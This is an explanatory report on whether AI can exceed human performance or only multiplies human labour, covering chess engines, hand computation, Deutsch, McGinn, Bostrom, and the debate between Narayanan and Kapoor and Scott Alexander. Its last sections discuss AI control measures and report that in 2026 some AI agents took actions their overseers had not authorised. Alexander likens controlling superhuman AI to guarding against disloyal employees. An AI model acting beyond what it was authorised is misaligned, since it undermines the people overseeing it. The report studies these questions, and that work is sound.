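# Whether AI can exceed human performance across tasks or only multiplies human labour

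## The question and the terms it uses

Researchers disagree about what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is, and in particular whether it can exceed human performance across tasks or only multiplies human labour. Some hold the tool view, which says that AI systems extend what people can do, as earlier machines did, and that people working with AI remain the right measure of what is possible. Others expect AI systems to outperform people at most kinds of intellectual work, perhaps in ways people could never match.

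A machine can exceed human performance at a task and also multiply human labour. A tower crane lifts loads that no person can lift, and builders use it to put up more storeys in a month. A chess program wins games that no person can win, and chess professionals use it to prepare their openings. Each machine is a tool that exceeds humans, because "tool" describes how people use it and "exceeds humans" describes its result on a task.

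The gap between programs and humans can be measured unusually well in chess. Players have Elo ratings, which are computed from past results, and a higher rating means that a player is more likely to win (Our World in Data, 2024). The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the rating of Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, at about 3700, and the highest rating that any human has reached at 2882. Under the Elo formula, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in ratings, a win counts as one point and a draw counts as half. The difference of 818 gives Stockfish an expected score of about 99 points in 100 games. This figure is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, but nobody disputes that Stockfish is stronger. In November 2020 another program, Komodo,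 beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura despite playing two pawns down.

### Performance, possibility and dependence

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three questions, and it helps to give each a name.

The *performance* question is whether the machine alone scores higher than people. An answer has to name the comparison group, meaning the people the machine competes against and the tools and time they have. Stockfish beats the world chess champion, but it is only evenly matched with a schoolchild who plays the moves given by another copy of Stockfish. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) set contests of raw superiority aside because he was asking whether machines can think, and he saw no reason "to penalise a man for losing in a race against an aeroplane". For the performance question, the result of the race is what matters, and the aeroplane outperforms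 the man.

*Possibility* concerns whether people could do the same as a machine with enough time and equipment. Turing described a "human computer", a clerk who follows a book of rules exactly and has an unlimited supply of paper, and he explained digital computers as machines meant to carry out any operation that such a clerk could. Conversely, a sufficiently patient clerk could work through Stockfish's program by hand and arrive at the same moves, although one move might take more than a lifetime. Stockfish is therefore far ahead of people on performance, even though it does nothing that they couldn't do in principle.

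If "equipment" covers any machine that people might build, however, the answer on possibility is yes for every task, because people could build the AI and then use it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, faces this problem in defining what it would mean for a machine to be far above the human level. It compares the machine with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the tools and knowledge available in 2010. The date is somewhat arbitrary, but without one, every machine would count as part of the human side as soon as it existed.

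*Dependence* is whether a machine's output still needs human work. A machine is labour-multiplying if it raises the output of each hour of human work but produces nothing without that work, and labour-replacing if it produces the output with no human work on the task. A crane is labour-multiplying because it needs an operator throughout every lift, even though the operator supplies none of the force. A chess program is labour-replacing because it can play a whole game without human help. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who hold the tool view, acknowledge in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that a human teamed with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it.

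Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence by whether a system still depends on people. Under this "human obsolescence" definition, a system would qualify if it performed virtually the same alone as it did with a large group of people. They decide against it, partly because the bar could be very high if people continue to add something to systems that already surpass them. They also point out that even a system that met this bar would need people to direct it towards outputs they find worthwhile. That is true, but the rest of this report uses "dependence" to mean needing people's help to produce a result, not needing them to say what they want.

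### Tasks, benchmarks, models and agents

A task is a piece of work with a starting point and some standard for judging the result. It can be as small as multiplying two numbers or as large as keeping a company's accounts, and how broadly we define it often determines whether a machine depends on human help to do it. A calculator does the multiplication without help once someone has pressed the keys, but it cannot keep the accounts. It therefore replaces labour on the small task and multiplies labour on the large one that contains it. Two people who disagree about whether it "replaces" anyone may have different tasks in mind.

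The choice of task matters for performance too. Stockfish is superhuman at winning chess games, but people judge some positions better than it does. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* shows a position in which White has extra pieces that can accomplish nothing, and a human player can easily see that the game is a draw. Stockfish, which relies heavily on searching ahead through possible moves, scores the position as winning for White. Winning games and judging any position are different tasks, and Stockfish's lead over people at the first does not carry over completely to the second.

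A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems with each other and with people. An exam can serve as one. OpenAI's model GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, which lawyers take to qualify. As Narayanan and Kapoor stress, this score is much weaker evidence about legal practice than about performance on exam questions, because the exam tests knowledge of the subject and leaves out much of what lawyers do for clients.

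Most of the systems now in dispute are built on language models, which are programs that continue a text. Developers start with a mathematical function that has billions of adjustable numbers, and they tune those numbers on an enormous body of writing until the function estimates well how likely each word or word fragment is to come next. Usually they then train it further to follow instructions and to solve problems whose answers a computer can check. To write a reply, the program calculates these probabilities, picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. ChatGPT and Claude work this way. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, distinguish these systems from earlier automation, which took over heavy labour or rote work such as the arithmetic in accounting. The new systems can converse and write, abilities that people had considered distinctly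 human.

An AI agent is a language model that acts through other software. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. The cycle ends when the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit on time or cost. A coding agent uses this loop to work on software. It opens and edits files, runs the tests, and makes further changes in response to error messages.

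Genewein and colleagues list among the achievements of 2026 the conversion of Bun, a 500,000-line codebase, from the programming language Zig to Rust in under two weeks. That is more than 35,000 lines a day, which no single programmer could approach. The speed is relevant to performance, but judging dependence would also require knowing how many hours people spent setting up the work and checking the result.

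### Four machines compared

The table classifies four machines by the three questions. The laboratory, which is hypothetical, would choose its experiments, run them with robots and write up the findings with no staff.

| Machine | Performance: does it alone score higher than people? | Possibility: could people do the same with enough time and equipment? | Dependence: does the output still need human work? |
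|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Yes, in speed and accuracy at arithmetic | Yes, with pencil and paper | Not for the sum itself; yes for the accounts that contain it |
| Chess engine | Yes at winning games; not at judging every position | Yes, by working through the program by hand, but never within the time limits of a game | Not during a game |
| Coding agent | On some tasks, most clearly in speed | Yes for ordinary software, which programmers already write | Usually: people say what they want and check what they get |
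| Fully automated laboratory (hypothetical) | Unknown: the absence of staff does not make its science good | Probably, if people may use the same instruments and take longer | No, by definition |

The laboratory needs no human work, yet it might do worse science than an ordinary university department, in which case it would replace labour without exceeding human performance. The crane is far stronger than any human but useless without an operator. Whether a system depends on human work therefore does not settle how well it performs. The clerk with the chess program shows that performance does not settle possibility either. An argument that moves from one of these questions to another needs an extra premise, and much of the dispute is about whether anyone has supplied it.

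The disagreement is over the coding agent. Its entries are hedged because they vary with the task and the date. Someone considering a small, well-specified programming problem will fill in the row differently from someone considering the whole job of a software engineer.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that performs at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds people on virtually all cognitive tasks.

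Both definitions roughly follow Genewein and colleagues, who set the upper bar at large groups of experts rather than individuals. Both terms also depend heavily on breadth. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Wilks (2019), in the Gresham College lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, explained that such a definition has to mention many domains because machines already beat people at arithmetic and chess, yet nobody calls a calculator superintelligent. For the same reason, Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

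The term AGI has no settled definition. Some authors define it as a single system that can perform all economically valuable tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the set of valuable tasks changes, because a task tends to lose its value once machines do it cheaply and people turn to other work. They also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. The term "human level" can mislead even those who accept it. Current systems are already well above people in many respects, such as how much text they can process in seconds, so the first system to reach the human median on most tasks would be superhuman on many of them.

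### Where the dispute comes from

The tool view is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's uncompleted design for a mechanical computer. She said it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" and had no pretensions to originate anything. Turing responded to her remark in 1950, and to a list of things that people said no machine would ever do: be kind, have a sense of humour, learn from experience, do something really new. He thought most such claims were generalisations from the machines people had seen, which were built for narrow purposes and had very little storage. He replied to Lovelace that machines frequently surprised him, since nobody sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as they learn it. He already took for granted that machines were better than people at arithmetic. In his imitation game, an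 interrogator puts written questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in its sums to avoid detection.

A year later Turing warned, in a passage Wilks quotes, that a machine that could think might think more intelligently than people do, and that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He thought it would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Since designing machines is one of those intellectual activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the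 first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge quotes this forecast, which turned out to be wrong, in *Technological Singularity*.

Bostrom's book popularized Good's idea in 2014. *AI as Normal Technology* responded to that tradition in 2025 by comparing AI to electricity and the internet and describing it as a technology that people can and should control.

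Narayanan and Kapoor are the main proponents of the tool view in its current form. Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, and Genewein and colleagues oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts catastrophe from superhuman AI. Genewein and colleagues are less certain about the consequences but think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large collectives of AI systems. The physicist David Deutsch belongs to neither camp. He holds that people can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand, which could be true even if a machine beat every living person at every timed task.

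## What it would mean for a task to be beyond humans in principle

Deutsch's view that people can understand anything any mind can understand rests partly on a 1930s result about what people do when they calculate. On its own, the result supports the weaker claim that no program does anything a person could not do by hand.

### The clerk who can run any program

Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, asked what a person does when calculating by rote. He imagined someone writing symbols on squared paper and broke the work into steps too simple to divide further. The person can use only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many some would look too alike to tell apart. The person can also take in only a few symbols at once, which is why nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.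 For similar reasons, Turing assumed that only a finite number of states of mind matter. At each step the person changes a symbol or looks at a nearby square, and the symbols in view and the person's state of mind together determine what comes next. A finite table of rules can therefore describe the whole process, and a machine can follow the table.

Turing argued that a machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by rote. The converse, that a person can do anything a program does, is easier to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines an "effective method" as a finite list of exact instructions that gives its result in a finite number of steps and that a person can carry out with only paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity. Any program for one of Turing's machines is such a list, so a person can work through it by hand,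 as the clerk could with Stockfish.

A person may be able to carry out a method "in principle" but be very far from able to do so in practice. The encyclopedia's example is the truth-table test, which checks whether a logical formula is true for every combination of true and false parts. The person writes one row for each combination, so a formula with n parts needs 2^n rows. A formula with 40 parts needs about 1.1 trillion rows, which would take about 35,000 years to write at one row a second.

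Some calculations would take one person longer than a lifetime. Turing's paper describes a person who does a single step at each sitting and then leaves a note explaining how to continue. Someone else could follow that note, so a series of clerks could complete the calculation.

### Working a language model by hand

A language model is a program, so people could run one by hand. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses that many adjustable numbers to produce each word or word fragment. As a rule of thumb, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so each fragment takes about 2 × 10^11 operations. One person doing one operation a second without sleep, or about 3.2 × 10^7 a year, would need about 6,300 years to produce one fragment and would complete a little over 1 percent of it in an 80-year life. Eight billion people splitting the work evenly at the same speed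 would do 25 operations each and finish in 25 seconds. A 500-word answer is perhaps 670 fragments, which would take one person about 4 million years and eight billion people less than five hours.

These figures ignore coordination, and they would be far too low even if people could pass notes instantly, because a model does its arithmetic in layers and each layer needs the results of the one before. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each layer takes four successive rounds of sums, and each sum adds up 10,000 products. However many people help, adding 10,000 numbers in pairs takes 14 steps, because each step only halves how many numbers are left. The multiplications add one more step, so at one second per step a round takes 15 seconds, a layer takes a minute, and one fragment takes 80 minutes. Most of the eight billion people would be idle for most of that time. Computer chips also have to do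 the steps in order, but each step takes them around a billionth of a second.

No individual can do the task, because the clerk would die long before completing the first fragment. Humanity as a whole could produce the answer, but only if it were given the parameters, which it could not have found by hand. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each fragment of training text, so training this model on 10 trillion fragments would take 6 × 10^24 operations and occupy all eight billion people for about 24 million years.

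None of them would need to understand the answer, either. Each person sees a few numbers, multiplies or adds them, and passes on the result. If the question was about a disease and the answer was in Hungarian, a clerk could do the job perfectly without knowing any medicine or Hungarian, or even that the numbers stood for words.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room. By following rules for manipulating Chinese characters, the man gives sensible answers to questions he cannot read. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common objection is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Both sides agree that the man himself does not understand Chinese, so a comparison between people and machines does not depend on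 which side is right.

Hand computation therefore shows that people can reproduce a machine's output, but not that they can understand it, because an effective method by definition requires no insight from the person carrying it out.

### Deutsch's stronger claim

In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. He argues that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, except where they lack speed or memory. He adds that technology can equalise both, and that people have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying. On this view, people could understand an AGI's explanations themselves.

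In a podcast interview, Patel's *David Deutsch*, Deutsch divided the question into hardware and software. On hardware, he said that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. The software question is whether there are concepts that humans are inherently unable to grasp. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that there may be, just as a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory. Deutsch replied in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the forum post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, that if the missing capacity is speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries.

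Rees could reply that some concepts need a special kind of brain. Deutsch responded in the interview that any special part of a brain, whether it produces love or mathematical insight, is connected to the rest by electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that computed the same signals could take its place, and a person born without that part could be fitted with one.

Most researchers would accept Deutsch's first premise, that thinking is computation. Genewein and colleagues note an exception, the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate. If he is right, brains might do something that computers cannot, which would not help the case for machines that surpass people.

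The premise about adding speed and memory is harder to assess. Deutsch needs the additions to become part of the person's own thinking. A separate computer does not achieve this, because its owner can read from its memory at only a few words a second and may never follow what it works out. Nobody can yet integrate the additions at close to the scale required, and if someone could, the result might be a computer doing nearly all of the thinking with a brain attached to it. Counting this as a human achievement would raise the same problem that led Genewein and colleagues to limit their human experts to the technology of 2010.

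The argument is most open to doubt in what it says about software. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and criticising them, and he infers that every thinking being must do it in fundamentally the same way. Turing's result does not imply this, because a universal computer can run any program it is given, whereas a person who wants to understand something new has to find the explanation or learn it from someone else.

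Deutsch guessed in the interview that an ape's brain could run a fully human intellect if someone rewired it neuron by neuron, because the ape's smaller memory would probably suffice. If so, a chimpanzee has more or less adequate hardware but still could not learn quantum theory, because it lacks the program and cannot write it. Humans may also lack some further program. Deutsch thinks they don't, because he believes the ability to create explanations has no level above the human one. He may be right, but this is a conjecture about minds, and the mathematics of computation gives it little support.

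Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, raised a different objection, that people differ greatly in what they manage to understand. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24 percent of American adults had the lowest level of literacy, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether those adults could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, apart from people with brain damage. He thought the others lacked knowledge and motivation, much as English speakers may never learn Mandarin because they have no good reason to make the effort.

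Patel found it odd that people would choose to do badly on tests and then choose worse-paid jobs. He said the IQ scores of identical twins who grew up in different families correlate at about 0.8, nearly as closely as one person's scores on different days. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that some unmeasured factor, such as how adults treat children with a certain appearance, might account for this one.

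Patel has the stronger argument about existing people. An unknown factor could explain any correlation, so Deutsch's answer gives no reason to expect the differences to disappear. Deutsch may still be right about what is possible, since twin studies measure how people turned out under the conditions they had. But if many adults can't understand a theory after any schooling that anyone has tried, they "could" understand it only in a weak sense.

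### Cognitive closure and differences of degree

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that some properties and theories may be beyond human understanding. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, are cognitively closed to the electron, and McGinn saw no reason to assume that humans have no such gaps.

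McGinn's main candidate was whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness. We know consciousness through introspection, which doesn't reveal anything about the brain. When we observe the brain, we never find consciousness there, and the theories we infer introduce only the concepts needed to explain what we observed. McGinn concluded that people will never find the link between the two. He did not think the link was supernatural, and a mind that formed concepts differently might find it ordinary.

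Turing's result does not refute this argument, because McGinn is talking about concepts, and a clerk can follow a procedure without grasping the concepts involved. The comparison with monkeys is weaker, because people can state the problem of consciousness, argue about it and reject bad answers, whereas a monkey cannot ask what an electron is. This suggests that people are closer to understanding consciousness than monkeys are to understanding electrons, although being able to ask a question does not guarantee being able to understand the answer. McGinn's argument also requires strict limits on the concepts that people can infer from observation, and physics has repeatedly extended those limits.

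Deutsch's claim faces a more mundane difficulty. People are finite, and no brain has the endless tape that Turing gave his machine. Someone who received a novel at a rate of one word a year would read it as everyone else does, only more slowly, and would be old by the end of the first paragraph. Memory imposes a similar limit. Notes can hold any number of facts, but to see how the facts fit together, a person has to hold enough of them in mind at once.

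A difference of degree in speed can determine whether a mind gets a result at all. A mind that is too slow will die, forget the beginning or no longer need the answer before it finishes the work. Some computer proofs, for example, are already too long for anyone to read. Whether to call this a difference of kind is in one respect only a question about words, since a slow reader and a fast one perform the same operations.

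### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three ways a mind could far exceed human minds. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a post for a reading group on the book, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at work they can divide up and do in parallel. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster than people at the tasks they can do. Bostrom explained this last form by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental ability.

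Working faster and adding people are not interchangeable. In the post's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people working together would find it only a little sooner. The same limit applies to the clerks running the language model, because beyond a certain point extra clerks just wait for others to finish.

Nobody knows how well a collective of minds would do at science. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reported that, by his own count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, and he blamed the way science is organised. A researcher who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, thought the problems had become harder. The first experiments had needed little more than a sheet of graphene and some wires, and each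 one he did after that was much more complicated. Forum comments are weak evidence, but the disagreement matters for collective superintelligence because better coordination among machines would remove an organisational bottleneck without making the remaining problems easier.

Universality rules out only a machine that computes something no clerk could ever compute, and none of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence requires that. Speed superintelligence is compatible with universality because the argument about the clerk already allows for any difference in speed, and collective superintelligence is compatible for much the same reason. A patient clerk could reproduce everything that a quality superintelligence wrote, but Bostrom defines this form by what people can do in practice, and people cannot use a method that takes 4 million years to answer a question.

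Bostrom distinguished between a mind's direct reach, which covers the tasks it can do as it stands, and its indirect reach, which also includes whatever it could do by first building a different kind of mind. He argued that the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but share the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. By the same reasoning, humanity shares that indirect reach if it can build any one of them. Deutsch's optimism about human potential is therefore easiest to defend as a claim about indirect reach, which Bostrom need not dispute, while worries about superintelligence mostly concern direct reach.

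### What digital systems can do that brains cannot

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve. The table pairs each with its closest human equivalent.

| Advantage | What it allows | Closest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books in seconds | Reading the same books over weeks |
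| Internal processing speed | Taking more steps in sequence, or more of them in parallel | Taking longer, or sharing the work among several people |
| Working memory and memorisation | Using far more material at once, and memorising large parts of the internet | Notes and libraries, which people consult a page at a time |
| Substrate independence | Moving to a better computer, possibly while running | None at present |
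| Lossless replication | Copying a system along with everything it has learned, and pausing or restoring it at will | Training a successor, which takes years |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Combining what many copies have learned | Teaching and writing, which lose much of the detail |

Deutsch says technology can equalise input speed, processing speed and memory. The differences are large. Bostrom estimated, according to *Superintelligence 5*, that computer components are ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster. A mind ten million times faster than a human one would get through about 27,000 years of thinking in a day. Component speed does not translate directly into speed of thought, since a program may need many more steps than a brain, but even a small fraction of that factor would be an enormous lead.

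Moving between computers, copying and sharing are a different kind of advantage, and universality has no bearing on them. They make it easier to produce a second mind with the same skills, without expanding what a mind can compute. A hospital that wants another surgeon has to wait for someone to finish a decade or more of training, whereas a company that wants another copy of a trained model needs only the hardware to run it.

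Identical copies can also learn together. Each copy works out how its parameters should change based on what it has just done, and the developers average these changes and apply the result to every copy. People cannot merge their memories in this way. Genewein and colleagues caution that recordings of someone else's actions may not be enough to learn how to make decisions, because they do not always show what caused what.

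Biological brains have some advantages too. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy. Genewein and colleagues also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people take in and give out information much more slowly than they process it internally. He thinks this bottleneck forces people to build deep models of the world and of each other, and that machines without it might never need to. If he is right, a system could store far more than any person and still lack some of the abstractions that people rely on. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up many of those abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues regard the question as unsettled.

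### What limits any intelligence

Some tasks are beyond humans because no system of any kind could do them. Genewein and colleagues group these limits under six headings, and the first is fundamental physics. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. Physics also limits how fast matter can compute and how much information a given region can hold.

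Time and materials impose further limits. If nobody can simulate a drug's effects accurately enough, then learning what it does to patients over five years takes five years, no matter who designs the trial. Building things also takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter are impossible to build with finite resources. Missing or imprecise measurements are a separate constraint, since no amount of thinking can make up for them.

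The last two headings come from mathematics. Complexity theory studies how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger. The travelling salesman problem, which Deutsch mentioned to Patel, is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 30 cities there are about 4 × 10^30 possible routes, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need roughly 10,000 times the age of the universe. Logic sets firmer limits. Turing proved in 1936 that some well-defined questions have no general method of solution, including whether a given machine will ever print a particular symbol. This limit applies to a superintelligence as much as to a human clerk with unlimited paper.

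Genewein and colleagues stress that we can conclude little from these limits about particular achievements, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain. The limits of complexity theory, for example, often apply to the worst case. Solving a travelling salesman problem doesn't require checking every route, and better methods find excellent routes through thousands of cities.

The same report also describes an upper bound on intelligence, based on a score proposed by two of its authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. An agent's score is the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ) over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An ideal agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It starts with every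 computable hypothesis about its surroundings, adjusts their probabilities as evidence comes in, and chooses the actions with the best expected long-term result. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but programs can approximate it more closely with more computing power.

AIXI is far from anything engineers can build, but it shows a difference between minds that universality leaves out. Two minds that can carry out exactly the same computations may need very different amounts of evidence to find the right hypothesis. One might see a pattern after ten observations and the other after ten million. Where observations are scarce, as with rare diseases or wars, the second mind may never see the pattern, even with unlimited time to think.

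### Could anyone test the in-principle claim?

Suppose a machine produced a physical theory whose predictions were always right, and the best physicists studied it for 30 years without understanding why it worked. McGinn could call this an example of cognitive closure. Deutsch could answer that the physicists needed better teaching, more memory or another 30 years, and no finite record of failure would prove him wrong. If they did eventually understand the theory, the question would still be open, because there might be another theory that nobody could understand.

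Researchers can test narrower claims by measuring how long experts take to understand a particular machine result, what help they need and how many give up. These measurements would be useful whichever philosopher is right, because they bear on whether people can check a machine's work before they have to act on it. If, as Deutsch argues, humans can understand every explanation, then it is always worth asking for one, even when the first attempt to follow it fails.

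The in-principle claim makes very little difference to the question of performance. A company defending its network against an attack has minutes or hours to respond. A patient with a fast-growing tumour needs a diagnosis within days, so a line of clerks who could reproduce the machine's diagnosis in 4 million years is no help, and the patient has to choose between the machine and the doctors available now.

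## The argument that AI only extends human power

The patient may not have to choose, because the doctors can use the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor build their version of the tool view on this possibility. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay they set out to describe a worldview rather than to defend a proposition, so they never list their premises, but their central argument comes down to four:

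1. What matters about AI is power, the ability to change one's environment, and not intelligence.
2. Human power comes from knowledge and tools rather than biology, so it has no fixed ceiling.
3. People can take up AI as one more tool.
4. Except where speed decides the result, people with AI do at least as well as AI alone.

They conclude that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help. This conclusion nearly follows from premise 4 alone. They use the other premises to explain why they compare AI with people who have it, whereas most writers on superintelligence compare it with people who don't.

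If no AI system is much more capable than the people who use AI to oversee it, then controlling AI is a far easier problem than Bostrom or Yudkowsky supposes. Narayanan and Kapoor also use this premise to argue that human labour will still be needed, however far AI advances.

### Power and intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the scale that writers on superintelligence often draw, with animals at one end, humans further along and AI far beyond them. They argue that nobody has a good definition of intelligence that covers different species, let alone a way to measure it on a single scale. They also think intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. People today differ very little in biology from people who lived before technology, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. In that sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors.

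The writer Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario that predicts very fast progress, responded for his team in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He pointed to a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the usual arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size, like intelligence, has no single definition. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Alexander thinks the same reasoning applies to intelligence. Nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

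Alexander is right that a vague quantity can support clear comparisons at the extremes. This answers the complaint about definitions but does not refute the claim about power, since a brilliant system with no money, tools or access to anything would change very little. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a chain in which greater capability can lead to greater power, and greater power to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they hope to prevent this from leading to greater power. They think the superintelligence camp has given up on preventing that step and relies instead on making powerful systems share human aims.

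In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their argument that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Even if a program could design a better bridge in a minute, building it would still have to wait for planning permission, steel and a construction crew.

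This is a reasonable way to think about AI's effects on society, but it changes the subject from performance to consequences. Someone who agrees that power matters most can still ask whether the program designs better bridges than engineers do. The answer also matters for power, because Narayanan and Kapoor's own chain begins with capability.

### Human ability without a biological ceiling

Alexander's main objection is that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible score in a forecasting contest, so he sees no reason to think that human brains reached the maximum at forecasting or anything else. He also denies that there is such a thing as "the human level". The most skilled person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the most skilled person in a city of a million, who will lose to the most skilled person in the world, and better methods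 and equipment keep raising the record. In the AI Futures Project post, he compares treating the current record as the highest possible to seeing that the fastest human runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they reject a biological conception of human ability, and asked whether Alexander thought they were suggesting that a time-travelling savanna-dweller could predict elections. In their view, human performance improves with better data, training and tools, and AI research may supply some of the training. An advance in AI can therefore improve both human and AI performance. They were puzzled that Alexander treated changes in human performance as a refutation of their argument when those changes were central to it.

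The reply is fair as an account of what they meant. Alexander's objection would work against someone who thought that unaided brains were close to perfect, but they never said so. However, if human ability includes whatever people can do with AI, then every improvement in AI is also an improvement in human ability, and nothing a machine did could show that it had surpassed people, however capable it became.

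People could also fall behind AI even if their abilities have no fixed ceiling. If one runner gets 1 percent faster every year and another gets 10 percent faster, the gap between them grows even though neither has a limit. Genewein and colleagues expect faster computers to have a similar effect. People could collect and process more data, though they would not read any faster. AI systems would benefit disproportionately because their advantages in speed, memory and copying all grow with computing power.

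### AI as one more tool

Narayanan and Kapoor think human intelligence is special because people can use tools and "subsume other intelligences" into their own. People have done this with writing, calculators and search engines, and they could probably do it with a language model too.

However, AI agents also use tools. An agent can call a calculator, search the web, run a laboratory simulation or pass part of its work to another model. If using tools makes human intelligence impossible to place on a scale, the same should be true of an agent's intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, correctly, that people built the agent's tools and gave it permission to use them, but most people didn't build their own tools either.

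AI may make humanity as a whole more powerful while making particular people less safe, because somebody else has it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most businesses to adopt AI slowly, since they have to change how they work and satisfy regulators. In May 2026 they acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker doesn't have to do either to cause harm. They want society to prepare by strengthening its defences. Until a hospital has finished adopting AI, it gains little from other people's ability to use it.

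Calling AI a "tool" can also imply that people control it, as a carpenter controls a hammer. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people can and should remain in control of AI, and they predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it. They prefer audits before a system goes into use, monitoring while it runs, automatic shut-offs, and strict limits on what each system can access to having a person approve every action. They expect that requiring such approval would either lead the person to approve actions without checking them or cause the system to lose out to a faster and less safe competitor.

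In 2026, AI agents took actions that the people responsible for them had not authorised. A system can therefore be useful to people without being fully under their control. Better permissions and monitoring might have prevented these failures, so the failures don't refute the claim that people can control AI. But they show that people have to establish control over each system separately, and can't assume it because the system is called a tool.

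It is harder to say whether such measures would work against much more capable systems. Alexander agrees that they are valuable while AI is close to the human level, but he compares dealing with AI beyond that level to espionage. People doing ordinary computer security can assume that their spam filter isn't working against them. An intelligence agency facing a hostile state has to worry that its own employees are disloyal, and no set of office rules removes that worry.

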